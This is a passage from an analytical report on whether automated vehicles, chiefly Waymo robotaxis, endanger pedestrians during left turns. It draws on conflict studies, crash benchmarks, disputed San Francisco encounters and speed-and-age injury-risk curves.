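| Lyft | 1,040.8 | 341 | 0.3 |
| Argoverse 2 (Argo AI) | 351.4 | 332 | 0.9 |
| Waymo, nuScenes and a Canadian winter-driving dataset | 11.5 | 582 | 51 |

Nearly half of the conflicts come from less than 12 hours of driving. Developers had picked those scenes as interesting, for example because the car met many other road users or the weather was bad. The conflicts are useful for studying how encounters unfold, but not for estimating how often they happen in ordinary driving.

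Alozi and Hussein compared the collision risk of different movements, with cars going straight as the baseline. For pedestrians, conflicts with right-turning cars were more than three times as risky, and conflicts with left-turning cars seemed milder than either. For cyclists, left turns were the riskiest movement, and right turns were less than half as risky as going straight.

This differs from New York's crash records, in which left turns injured more people than right turns. But Alozi and Hussein estimated how dangerous a conflict was once it had happened, without counting how many turns the cars made. Left turns could have milder conflicts and still cause more injuries if those conflicts were more frequent.

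The baseline is also unusual because in at least 63% of the conflicts with cars going straight, pedestrians were jaywalking or crossing against the signal. Those conflicts were more severe than the others. Right turns were still much riskier than going straight, but this baseline may make left turns look safer than a comparison with lawful crossings would.

A left turn across oncoming traffic could also be milder because most pedestrians finish crossing while the car waits for a gap, as often happened with the drivers Lord observed in Hamilton. That would be true however well the car predicts pedestrians' movements.

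As Alozi describes it, the study's version of PET covers only cars that arrive after the person has left the crossing point, so it leaves out a car that cuts in front of a waiting pedestrian. The researchers may have applied this definition loosely, since one of their examples is a cyclist who had to pass behind the car.

In one recorded right turn, the automated car had detected a pedestrian crossing against a red light but kept accelerating until it was 10 m from the point where their paths crossed. It then braked sharply, and the pedestrian hesitated before crossing. In another recorded encounter, the car stopped completely, then started moving again while a pedestrian was still approaching on the crosswalk, before correcting itself. Some pedestrians ran to get out of the way of cars that slowed unevenly.

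In the most serious left-turn example, the car waited at a stop sign, then turned without slowing for a cyclist who was leaving a residential area and heading for a bike lane across the street. The two nearly collided, and the cyclist had to slow down and go behind the car. Alozi suggests that the software may have predicted the wrong path. The same mistake could happen with a pedestrian at the exit crosswalk, although there is usually more time to correct it when the person is on foot.

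Alozi and Hussein also used extreme value theory to predict about 2.2 collisions with pedestrians and cyclists per million kilometres, but this figure is unreliable. Their fitted curve gives each of the 173 closest encounters a 6% chance of being a collision. They scaled this 6% up from 27,860 km to a million kilometres without multiplying it by the 173 encounters. Multiplying by 173 would give about 370 collisions per million kilometres, or roughly ten during the recordings. The study describes near-collisions but no collisions, so the curve must also be badly wrong.

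The cars also did not always drive themselves. Alozi chose fleets that operated in autonomous mode "for the majority of their travel", and the results do not separate autonomous from manual driving. A human driver could have been responsible for some of the good or bad behavior in these examples.

### Automated and human-driven cars in Argoverse 2

Argoverse 2 is a public dataset of 250,000 short traffic scenes that Argo AI recorded in six US cities before the company closed in 2022. The scenes include pedestrians near both the data-collection car and ordinary cars on the same streets, so researchers can compare how people respond to each.

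In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) selected cases where the paths of a vehicle and a pedestrian came within 10 cm of each other, though not necessarily at the same moment. They then identified the high-risk cases using a version of time to collision (TTC) that follows a turning car's curved path, which avoids the straight-line error described earlier. They used these cases to train two models of pedestrian behavior, one for encounters with the data-collection car and one for encounters with human-driven cars.

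In the models, pedestrians reacted faster to the data-collection car and crossed more slowly in front of it. In simulations, encounters with it also led to fewer conflicts, and pedestrians gave way more often.

The lower conflict rate is therefore not clear evidence of better driving. If pedestrians are more likely to stop for a car covered in sensors, conflicts can fall without the car yielding more often than a human driver would. On an exit crosswalk, where the pedestrian normally has priority, more yielding by pedestrians could indicate a problem. The comparison also relies on model-generated encounters, so any errors in the models affect it.

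It is uncertain whether the "automated" car was driving itself. Pu and colleagues define it only as the car that collected the data, and note that pedestrians might have recognised it as a test vehicle. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) lists Argoverse 2 as autonomous but does not use it in its analysis. The results are best read as a comparison of how people respond to a car that looks automated and to one that doesn't, and they could hold even if a human was driving both.

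Recordings made from a car can also introduce bias. The car's sensors capture nearly everything that happens next to it but can miss pedestrians who are further away or hidden behind traffic, so the sample of encounters with human-driven cars could be less complete.

Rahmani and colleagues studied conflicts between vehicles at all-way stops in recordings from Waymo and Lyft. The automated vehicles kept larger safety margins than human drivers, but the two companies' fleets behaved noticeably differently. The study did not include pedestrians, but this difference is a reason not to assume that Argo AI's cars behaved like today's robotaxis.

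### Two disputed encounters in San Francisco

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports on a CNN investigation into close calls between Waymo's robotaxis and pedestrians and cyclists. The investigation also found that robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human driving. Two San Francisco cases show that it can be hard to judge whether a car treated a pedestrian properly.

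In late 2024, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler filmed himself trying to use a marked crosswalk near his home. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how he would step onto the crosswalk, look at the approaching car and wait to see whether it would stop. In one week, he recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars that did not stop, including some that drove past while he was standing on a small median halfway across. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. Fowler objected that a prediction should not override a law that protects him.

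A person who steps onto the crosswalk and then waits may intend to let the car pass. If software learns from recordings in which most people who pause let the car go first, it will predict that the next person will too. The car therefore keeps going, and the person keeps waiting because it hasn't stopped. No collision happens, so the prediction looks correct, even though the car failed to yield. A developer can prevent this by making the car stop for anyone on the crosswalk, even someone who seems likely to wait.

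Calculating a failure rate requires the number of cars that stopped as well as the number of failures. Human drivers may not be much better at this crosswalk. *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, a blog post about the column, reports that many human drivers also went through without stopping, on a street with a 35 mph speed limit.

Neither account of Fowler's test mentions a left turn, and the cars that "zip right past" were probably going straight. A car going 35 mph (56 km/h) needs about 41 m to stop when braking gently at 3 m/s². A car turning left at 27 km/h needs about 9 m, so it can wait longer before braking to see what a pedestrian will do. The cars might therefore yield more often when turning, but the same reliance on prediction could still lead them to cut in front of a hesitant pedestrian.

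The second case happened in August 2026 in the Noe Valley neighbourhood. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) gives both sides, based on reporting by the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street at Duncan Street with his two-year-old daughter when she fell. A Waymo car that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection. Fisher pushed the girl's stroller between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. He believes he narrowly prevented the car from hitting her.

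Waymo says the car's sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had already stopped before Fisher moved the stroller in front of it. Fisher also told the *Chronicle* that the car seemed to have detected them and was displaying a signal that it would yield, but said he did not wait to see whether it would stop.

The 4 m distance fits both accounts. A car that has just pulled away and is moving at 3 m/s can stop in less than a metre by braking hard, so it could have stopped 4 m away whether or not the stroller was in front of it. The car's recording should show which happened first.

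Neither side says whether the car was turning. Fisher and his daughter were crossing Sanchez Street, so a car coming from Duncan Street would have had to turn left or right to reach their crosswalk, but one already on Sanchez could have gone straight.

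## Do automated vehicles hit fewer pedestrians when turning left?

Automated vehicles probably hit fewer pedestrians when turning left, but neither Waymo nor the main independent studies count these crashes separately. Through June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. Left turns likely account for some of that reduction. How much depends on what share of human drivers' pedestrian crashes involve left turns and on how often the robotaxis turn left.

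### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares injury crashes over those miles with the number expected from human drivers. The ranges assume that crashes occur independently (a Poisson distribution) and that the human figure is exact.

| Injury crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference (95% range) |
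|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% (−97% to −84%) |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% (−98% to −94%) |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% (−58% to −36%) |

The pedestrian row combines all manoeuvres, including driving straight and turning right, and the intersection row excludes pedestrians, so neither row isolates left turns across a crosswalk.

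The intersection row gives some evidence of how the cars deal with oncoming traffic. Even at the unfavourable end of the range, Waymo had 6% of the expected crashes. Its cars were therefore in fewer left-turn crashes with other vehicles than human drivers would have been, unless left turns cause less than about 6% of human drivers' intersection crashes. All three rows count crashes regardless of fault, so they include crashes in which a human driver turned left into a Waymo car.

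The smallest improvement is in front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes. A car that stops for a pedestrian halfway through a left turn can be hit from behind in this type of crash.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The benchmark is based on police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. A later paper by five Waymo employees, *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), gives separate crash rates for freeways and surface streets.

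Waymo then makes two adjustments. One accounts for unreported crashes. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without that correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63 instead of 93, and Waymo's seven would be 89% fewer than expected instead of 93%. The 32% is a national estimate for all injury crashes, so it may be wrong for pedestrian crashes in these cities.

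The other adjustment accounts for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles downtown and one elsewhere, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average rate is 1.6. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, its crash rate should be compared with a human rate of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, nearly twice as high. Waymo makes this calculation for small areas of each city.

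The benchmark does not adjust for time of day or for how often drivers turn. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Including them is appropriate for estimating how many injuries the robotaxis prevent on today's streets, but the comparison doesn't show whether the robotaxis drive better than a sober, attentive person.

Data on Waymo's own crashes come from reports under the Standing General Order, which requires companies to tell NHTSA about crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, mainly by dropping the requirement to report minor property damage. Companies must still report any crash with an alleged injury, so the change should have little effect on the pedestrian count. Waymo (2025) describes in its release notes how it handled the change.

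### An independent comparison

Researchers at IIHS, the insurance institute behind several of the human-driver studies discussed earlier, made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read reports of automated-vehicle crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of 736 crashes to police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159.

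Of those crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The judgement is subjective, but including the "maybe" crashes raises Waymo's rate.

One of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian, compared with about four expected at the human rate. The ratio was 0.24, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 1.69, so these data alone can't show that Waymo hit fewer pedestrians.

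The comparison also depends heavily on the benchmark. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 0.084 police-reported pedestrian crashes per million miles. Waymo's 93 expected crashes equal 0.34 per million miles, about four times that rate. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the remaining difference is probably due to location. Teoh and colleagues used whole urbanized areas, including suburbs where few people walk, while Waymo's cars do much of their driving in central San Francisco and other dense neighborhoods.

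Waymo's benchmark is therefore probably more accurate. But even at the lower IIHS rate, about 23 pedestrian crashes would be expected over 271.3 million miles. Seven crashes is 69% fewer, with a range of 37% to 88%, so the overall reduction in pedestrian crashes does not depend on Waymo's adjustments.

### What seven crashes imply about left turns

If a quarter of the 93 pedestrian crashes expected from human drivers happened during left turns, that would be about 23 crashes. Even if all seven of Waymo's pedestrian crashes happened during left turns, Waymo would have had about 70% fewer than human drivers.

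The one-quarter share is only an illustration. In New York, left turns accounted for 19% of the pedestrians and cyclists killed or severely injured. In the national crash sample described earlier, the exit-crosswalk conflict accounted for 10.5% of injured pedestrians, with a wide margin of error. The table applies these shares to different benchmarks. The last column shows the result if only one of Waymo's seven crashes happened during a left turn, which is about the number expected from New York's share.

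| Pedestrian crashes expected of human drivers | Left-turn share | Expected left-turn crashes | Difference if all seven were left turns | Difference if one was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 25% (illustration) | 23.3 | −70% (−88% to −38%) | −96% (−100% to −76%) |
| 93 | 19% (New York) | 17.7 | −60% (−84% to −18%) | −94% (−100% to −68%) |
| 93 | 10.5% (national) | 9.8 | −28% (−71% to +48%) | −90% (−100% to −43%) |
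| 63, without the correction for unreported crashes | 19% | 12.0 | −42% (−77% to +20%) | −92% (−100% to −54%) |
| 23, at the IIHS rate | 19% | 4.3 | +61% (−35% to +232%) | −77% (−99% to +28%) |

If all seven crashes were left turns, the reduction relative to Waymo's benchmark would be statistically clear only if the left-turn share were above about 15.5%. New York's share is above that threshold, but the national share is not.

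New York is probably the better guide. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes of all kinds that Waymo's benchmark predicts, and it has far more signals and crosswalks than most of the country. New York's 19% also covers only deaths and severe injuries, while Waymo counts all injuries. Turning cars are relatively slow, so their share of all injuries may be higher. But the New York figure includes cyclists and many turns from one-way streets, and Phoenix and Los Angeles have much wider roads.

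The "all seven" column is almost certainly too pessimistic, because one of the seven should be the January 2026 crash in Santa Monica. In that crash, a Waymo car hit a child who was crossing midblock, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

A researcher could fairly easily replace this column with a real count, because Waymo publishes the federal report number of every crash in its comparison. The researcher would look up the seven pedestrian crashes and read what each car was doing. Finding the matching human figure would take longer, because it requires sorting police records in each city by the driver's movement.

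### Miles driven and turns made

All of these estimates are per mile, so they are less informative about the risk of each turn if automated vehicles make fewer unprotected left turns than human drivers do.

If a robotaxi fleet planned its routes to make a quarter as many unprotected left turns per mile as human drivers, and hit half as many pedestrians per mile during those turns, it would still hit twice as many pedestrians per turn.

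Waymo's cars make some unprotected left turns. Platform Aeronaut, a website that republishes crash reports from the federal database, has several examples from San Francisco. In its *Report 30270-10717* (2025), a Waymo car makes one from the right-hand lane of a double turn lane. In *Report 30270-10886* (2025), another waits for oncoming traffic on a green light before turning. Waymo therefore doesn't ban these turns completely, but the reports don't show how often its cars make them or whether the routing software avoids some.

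Waymo's public data don't answer this either, because they give miles by location but don't count turns. Based on the table above, if New York's share applies and only one of the seven crashes involved a left turn, Waymo would have to make 94% fewer unprotected left turns per mile than human drivers for the risk per turn to be equal. If all seven involved left turns, 60% fewer would be enough. A company that wants to avoid difficult turns could conceivably make 60% fewer, but 94% fewer seems unlikely for a taxi service that has to reach addresses all over a city.

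The bias could also go the other way. Taxis pick people up and drop them off in busy places, so they may meet more pedestrians per turn than other cars in the same neighborhood. Weighting the benchmark by area corrects for only part of this.

If the goal is fewer injuries in a city, avoiding a dangerous turn is as good as making it safely, provided the replacement route is safer. But three right turns take the car across more crosswalks than one left turn, and test-fleet recordings suggest that conflicts during right turns may be more severe than those during left turns. A company could settle most of these questions by publishing how many unprotected left turns its cars make and how many of those turns involve someone on or about to enter the exit crosswalk.

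### Crashes with oncoming traffic

Most automated-vehicle companies do not publish the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted automated-vehicle crash reports into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covers 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024. In 576 of them, the automated vehicle had no human driver on board.

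One category is "turn across path", in which one vehicle turns across the path of another. The share of driverless crashes in this category was 0.23 to 0.46 times the share of human-driven crashes. The range covers several definitions of a crash serious enough to report to police.

A smaller share does not by itself mean a lower rate, but multiplying the two comparisons gives a rough estimate:

relative rate of a crash type = relative rate of all crashes × relative share of that type

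For Waymo, the IIHS study gives a relative rate of 0.32 for all crashes. Jang also reports results for a narrower definition of "driverless" that covers almost only Waymo cars, and there the relative share of turn-across-path crashes is 0.09 to 0.32. Multiplying the two gives 0.03 to 0.10, or 90% to 97% fewer turn-across-path crashes per mile. This is close to Waymo's 96% reduction in intersection injury crashes, but it doesn't independently confirm that figure because the studies use many of the same crash reports.

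The main doubt is whether the language model sorted the crashes correctly. The crash types it assigned matched the coded federal data 74% of the time, but those data can't be used to check turn-across-path crashes specifically. Jang therefore also made a cautious estimate, which counted every crash between vehicles as turn-across-path if either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. In this estimate, the driverless share was still only 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share. But the ratio rose to 1.24 when Jang reweighted the human data to resemble the places where automated vehicles drive, so the result depends partly on the model's sorting.

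Human analysts at NHTSA also found few of these crashes. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) reports that turn-across-path crashes were 3% of 1,437 crashes involving automated light vehicles from July 2021 to June 2025. The analysis does not compare automated vehicles with human drivers, and many of the crashes were too minor for a human driver to have reported.

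Turn-across-path crashes involve two vehicles, so none of these results covers pedestrians. They suggest that automated vehicles handle oncoming traffic well, but a car could do that and still misjudge whether someone is about to step off the curb.

### Why another study found higher odds when turning

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. According to Jang's summary, automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash than human-driven vehicles in most situations, but 1.98 times the odds when turning.

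Their sample combined automated vehicles with driver-assistance cars, in which a human is responsible for the turn. This matters because the two groups crash in different ways. *Driving with Influence* (2026), an analysis of 1,375 federal crash records, found that one of the clearest differences was what the vehicles were doing beforehand. Jang restricted the comparison to vehicles without a human driver on board.

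The studies also cover different years. Abdel-Aty and Ding used reports filed before their paper was published in 2024, while Jang's data run to the end of 2024. In 2024 alone, Waymo drove about 40 million of the 50 million miles in the IIHS study, so a year's difference can change which vehicles dominate a sample.

The studies also asked different questions. Abdel-Aty and Ding compared the odds of a crash under matched conditions, with all kinds of turning pooled. Jang looked at one type of collision that can happen during a turn. An invented example shows that both could be right:

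| Out of 100 crashes | Human drivers | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Turning, hit by or hitting crossing traffic | 10 | 3 |
| Turning, hit from behind | 2 | 17 |
| Not turning | 88 | 80 |

The odds that a crash happened during a turn are 1.8 times as high for automated vehicles as for human drivers, but the share of crashes that were with crossing traffic is 0.3 times the human share.

Real-world crash data partly support this explanation. *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety* (Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues, 2026) grouped 555 crashes of Cruise and Waymo vehicles from 2014 to 2023 by their sequence of events. In the left-turn group, 83% of the automated vehicles' crashes were rear-end collisions, while 69% of human drivers' crashes were angle collisions.

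But left turns made up only 7.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes, compared with 13.7% of human drivers' crashes, so rear-end collisions during left turns can't explain the higher odds for turning in general. Right turns might explain them, since they made up a larger share of the automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes.

Andriola and colleagues attribute the small share of left-turn crashes to caution, but avoiding left turns would also lower the share, and their data can't separate the two effects. The left-turn group has only about 40 crashes, and some may not have involved left turns, because the most common sequence in the group begins with the automated vehicle merging left.

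### Hit while yielding to a pedestrian

An automated car that stops partway through a left turn can be hit from behind. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9931* (2025) describes a crash on a rainy morning in San Francisco in February 2025. A northbound Waymo car began a left turn on a green light. A pedestrian started crossing the street the car was entering, from the south side and just outside the marked crosswalk. The Waymo car stopped, but a driver making the same turn directly behind it kept going and hit the Waymo car's rear corner. Nobody reported an injury.

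This closely matches the earlier example of two cars turning through one gap, here with a same-direction pedestrian. The automated car protected the pedestrian, but the human driver behind it did not react.

Other reports describe variations:

- In Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo car waited for a car going straight to pass, then began an unprotected left turn behind it and stopped for pedestrians entering the crosswalk. The other car then stopped and reversed into it.
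- In Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), a Waymo car turning left at a four-way stop slowed for a pedestrian and was in a collision with a motorcycle. Nobody reported an injury.
- In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13957* (2026), a Waymo car moved forward on green, then stopped to let oncoming traffic pass before turning left. The car behind drove into it, and the Waymo passenger alleged a minor injury.

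The same thing can happen before a right turn. In Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14099* (2026), a Waymo car preparing to turn right slowed for a pedestrian and was in a collision with an SUV.

None of these examples involves an automated vehicle hitting a pedestrian during a left turn. But they are only a handful of the 2,668 separate incidents in Jang's collection, so they don't show that it has never happened. The companies also write the reports themselves. Jang's language model identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the coded data showed that it was, apparently because the model followed the company's wording.

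Andriola and colleagues conclude from the narratives they read that hesitation during permissive turns sometimes surprises the driver behind. That is plausible, and the February 2025 example fits it. However, the many rear-end collisions don't show that other drivers run into automated vehicles unusually often.

In the IIHS study, 13 of Waymo's 64 crashes were two-vehicle collisions in which another driver hit the Waymo car from behind. Per mile, Waymo cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers were. The 95% interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 0.35 to 1.03, so Waymo's true rate could be about the same as the human rate but is unlikely to be much higher. These collisions make up a large share of Waymo's crashes mainly because other kinds of crash have become rare.

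That average covers all driving, so a car could be hit from behind less often overall but more often during left turns, where sudden stops are hardest for other drivers to anticipate. To find out, researchers would need to know how often automated vehicles stopped in the middle of a turn and how often other drivers hit them there.

### Other companies and supervised systems

Waymo's low crash rate may not hold for other companies. A Cruise robotaxi crashed during an unprotected left turn in 2022. IIHS judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes possibly reportable, two of them with pedestrians, but Cruise published too little mileage data for IIHS to calculate a rate. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

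Regulators' investigations don't show whether automated vehicles hit fewer pedestrians when turning left. NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo's fifth-generation system in 2024, but it concerned how the cars responded to traffic signals and signs and whether they hit stationary or nearly stationary objects, such as gates. A car that responded wrongly to a signal could turn left when it shouldn't, but the investigation did not focus on people in crosswalks.

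Supervised systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving need separate evidence. Andriola and colleagues cite independent tests in which Tesla's system drove through stop signs and slowed to a stop at green lights. Either error could endanger someone during a left turn, but a crash rate can't be calculated from a list of errors. Even a crash rate would measure the system and its supervising driver together. If the system fails to stop for someone on the exit crosswalk, whether the pedestrian is hit can depend on whether the driver is paying attention and brakes in time, and crash records omit the failures that drivers correct.

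## Which of these interactions matter most?

Fast left turns probably matter most for preventing serious injuries, although slow failures to yield are far more common and would rank first by number of conflicts. Left turns as a whole account for far fewer pedestrian deaths than cars going straight. The ranking may be different for automated vehicles, but companies have not published the data needed to work it out.

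A ranking by injury needs three quantities:

expected serious injuries = number of encounters × chance that an encounter ends in a collision × chance that a collision causes a serious injury

Roadside cameras count encounters fairly well. The chance of a collision is much less certain, because the estimates of crashes per conflict described earlier combine slow and fast turns. The chance of a serious injury depends mainly on the car's speed at impact and the pedestrian's age.

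### How speed and age affect injury

The most recent US estimate comes from Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*. They analysed 202 crashes from Michigan, California, New Jersey and Texas in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit someone aged 16 or over. The crash databases overrepresent severe cases, so they weighted the data to match national injury patterns. They defined "serious" injuries as those scoring at least 3 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard medical scale, and included deaths.

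On average, the risk of serious injury reaches 10% at 15 mph (24 km/h). According to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), it is 18% at 20 mph and 67% at 35 mph, while the risk of death rises from 1% to 19%. (The preprint's discussion gives 67% for 30 mph, but its own curve gives about 50% there.)

For a vehicle with a hood of average height, and averaging over men and women, the formula for serious injury is

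risk = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = −0.460 + 0.091 × (speed − 42.79) + 0.029 × (age − 42.42)

with speed in km/h. The table applies this formula, and the matching one for deaths, to two ages.

| Impact speed | Serious injury, age 30 | Serious injury, age 70 | Death, age 30 | Death, age 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 4% | 11% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | 7% | 20% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
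| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 14% | 35% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 26% | 53% | 2% | 6% |

A 70-year-old hit at 15 mph has about the same risk of serious injury as a 30-year-old hit at 23 mph. An older analysis by the AAA Foundation, based on US crashes from the 1990s, found a slightly bigger gap, with 25 mph at age 70 equivalent to 35 mph at age 30. In the newer data, being 40 years older multiplies the odds of serious injury by about 3.2, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 10, so the size of the age effect is uncertain.

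The curve is also least well supported at the speeds of most left turns. Only a quarter of the 202 crashes happened below 12 mph, so the low-speed estimates depend on about 50 cases and on the assumed shape of the curve.

Hood height affects the risk of serious injury less in a turn than on a fast road. At 15 mph, the risk is 9% for a car of median height and 11% for a pickup, but at 35 mph it is 52% and 91%. This is some evidence against the earlier suggestion that tall fronts explain why pickups kill more people in turns. Monfort and Mueller separately estimate a large effect of height on the risk of death at all speeds, but the effect is not statistically significant.

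German data cover some factors missing from the US curve. In *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, Schubert, Babisch and colleagues found that the oldest pedestrians had the highest risk of serious injury and that children had a higher risk of injury than young adults. Trucks and buses were more likely than passenger vehicles to cause serious injuries at low speeds. The underside of the vehicle caused 20% of the most severe injuries in heavy-vehicle collisions and 6% in passenger-vehicle collisions. A slow left turn by a bus can therefore be much more dangerous than the table suggests.

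Road safety researchers often treat a 10% risk of serious injury as the limit for a "safe" speed. Using that limit, the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a British review, recommends a maximum of 10 mph where pedestrians are especially common. Under the US formula, a 70-year-old's risk reaches 10% at almost exactly the same speed.

### How fast do turning cars hit people?

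Police reports rarely give a reliable impact speed. In *Representative Pedestrian Collision Injury Risk Distributions for a Dense-Urban US ODD*, Waymo researchers Campolettano, Scanlon and Victor measured it using dashboard cameras, accelerometers and GPS in a fleet of human-driven vehicles. (ODD means operational design domain, the conditions an automated vehicle is designed for.) In about 66 million miles on Los Angeles streets, they found 42 collisions with pedestrians.

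More than half of the impacts were below 10 mph, and 38 of the 42 were below 20 mph. Every right-turning vehicle hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph, but impact speeds for left-turning vehicles ranged from below 10 mph to over 20 mph. Most right-turning drivers had started from a stop and had not yet picked up speed, while left-turning drivers often hit the pedestrian near the end of the turn, after accelerating across the intersection.

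Campolettano and colleagues had no medical records, so they used a German risk curve to estimate the injuries. They estimated about 14 moderate or worse injuries among the 42 pedestrians, including about three serious ones. Two collisions each had a serious-injury risk above 50%, so together they account for at least a third of the estimated serious injuries. On that curve, a 50% risk requires about 36 mph, so both vehicles were probably going straight. A few fast left turns could similarly cause much of the serious harm from left turns, but the sample is too small to show it.

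Crash records from Utah cover many more collisions. *Right-Turn Safety for Walking/Bicycling* (Singleton, Mekker and colleagues, 2023) compared pedestrian crashes from 2010 to 2019 at intersections with signals. The counts marked "about" are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Driver's movement | Crashes | Fatal or serious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning right | 1,017 | 65 | 6.4% |
| Turning left | about 910 | about 130 | 14.1% |
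| Going straight | about 810 | about 170 | 21.1% |

Right turns account for the most crashes but the fewest serious ones. Singleton and colleagues attribute the difference to speed, which fits the Los Angeles measurements. But a larger share of left-turn crashes also happened in poor light (44%, compared with 29% of right-turn crashes) and in rain or snow (16%, compared with 7%). Drivers brake later when they see a pedestrian later, so visibility may explain part of the difference in severity.

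### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a city has two kinds of left-turn conflict. In the common one, a driver rolls slowly toward an opposite-direction pedestrian who has just stepped off the curb. In the rarer one, a driver rushes through a short gap in oncoming traffic and reaches the exit crosswalk at 20 mph as a same-direction pedestrian passes the middle of the street. The frequencies and speeds are invented, but the injury risks come from Monfort and Mueller's formulas for a pedestrian of average age.

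| | Slow, opposite-direction | Fast, same-direction |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts a year | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Chance that a conflict ends in a collision | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Collisions a year | 10 | 6 |
| Impact speed | 8 mph | 20 mph |
| Chance of a serious injury | 4% | 19% |
| Serious injuries a year | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Deaths a year | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The slow conflict is ten times as common and causes more collisions, but the fast one causes about three times as many serious injuries and six times as many deaths. A city that ranked these conflicts by how often cameras recorded them would work on the slow one first.

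The reversal depends heavily on how likely each type of conflict is to end in a collision. If fast conflicts were no more likely to do so than slow ones, they would cause one collision and 0.2 serious injuries a year. Slow conflicts would then rank first on every measure except deaths, where the two would be nearly equal. Fast conflicts are probably more likely to end in a collision, because the driver has less time to react, but no study cited here measures how much more likely.

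Age can also cancel the difference. If the pedestrians in the slow collisions were all 70 and those in the fast ones were all 30, each kind would cause about 0.85 serious injuries a year.

### How safety bodies have ranked the left turn

Official rankings mostly began as guides for designing automatic braking and warning systems. *Primary Pedestrian Crash Scenarios* (Jermakian and Zuby, 2011), an IIHS study, covers 224,000 pedestrians hit by the fronts of passenger vehicles in the US from 2005 to 2009. In 65,000 of these cases (29%), the vehicle was turning and the pedestrian was crossing, but these cases included only 561 of the 13,193 deaths (4%). The study lists this as one of three main scenarios and does not separate left turns from right turns.

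A later US government ranking separated left and right turns. In *Crash Avoidance Needs and Countermeasure Profiles for Safety Applications*, Swanson, Yanagisawa and colleagues (2016) used crashes from 2011 and 2012 to choose five priorities for systems that let cars communicate by radio with pedestrians' devices. An earlier federal project had listed four priorities, including both turns.

| Scenario | Share of crashes | Share of cost | Share of fatal crashes |
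|---|---|---|---|
| Going straight, pedestrian crossing | 37.4% | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Turning left, pedestrian crossing | 22.9% | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| Turning right, pedestrian crossing | 8.1% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Going straight, pedestrian beside the road | 6.7% | 10.3% | 10.9% |
| Going straight, pedestrian in the road | 3.7% | 11.6% | 14.4% |

The left turn ranks second by number of crashes but fourth by cost, which includes medical care, lost work and the value of lost life and health. Crashes with pedestrians who are in the road for reasons other than crossing, such as working on a broken-down car, rank fifth by number but second by cost. Swanson and colleagues chose their priorities by cost and still included the left turn.

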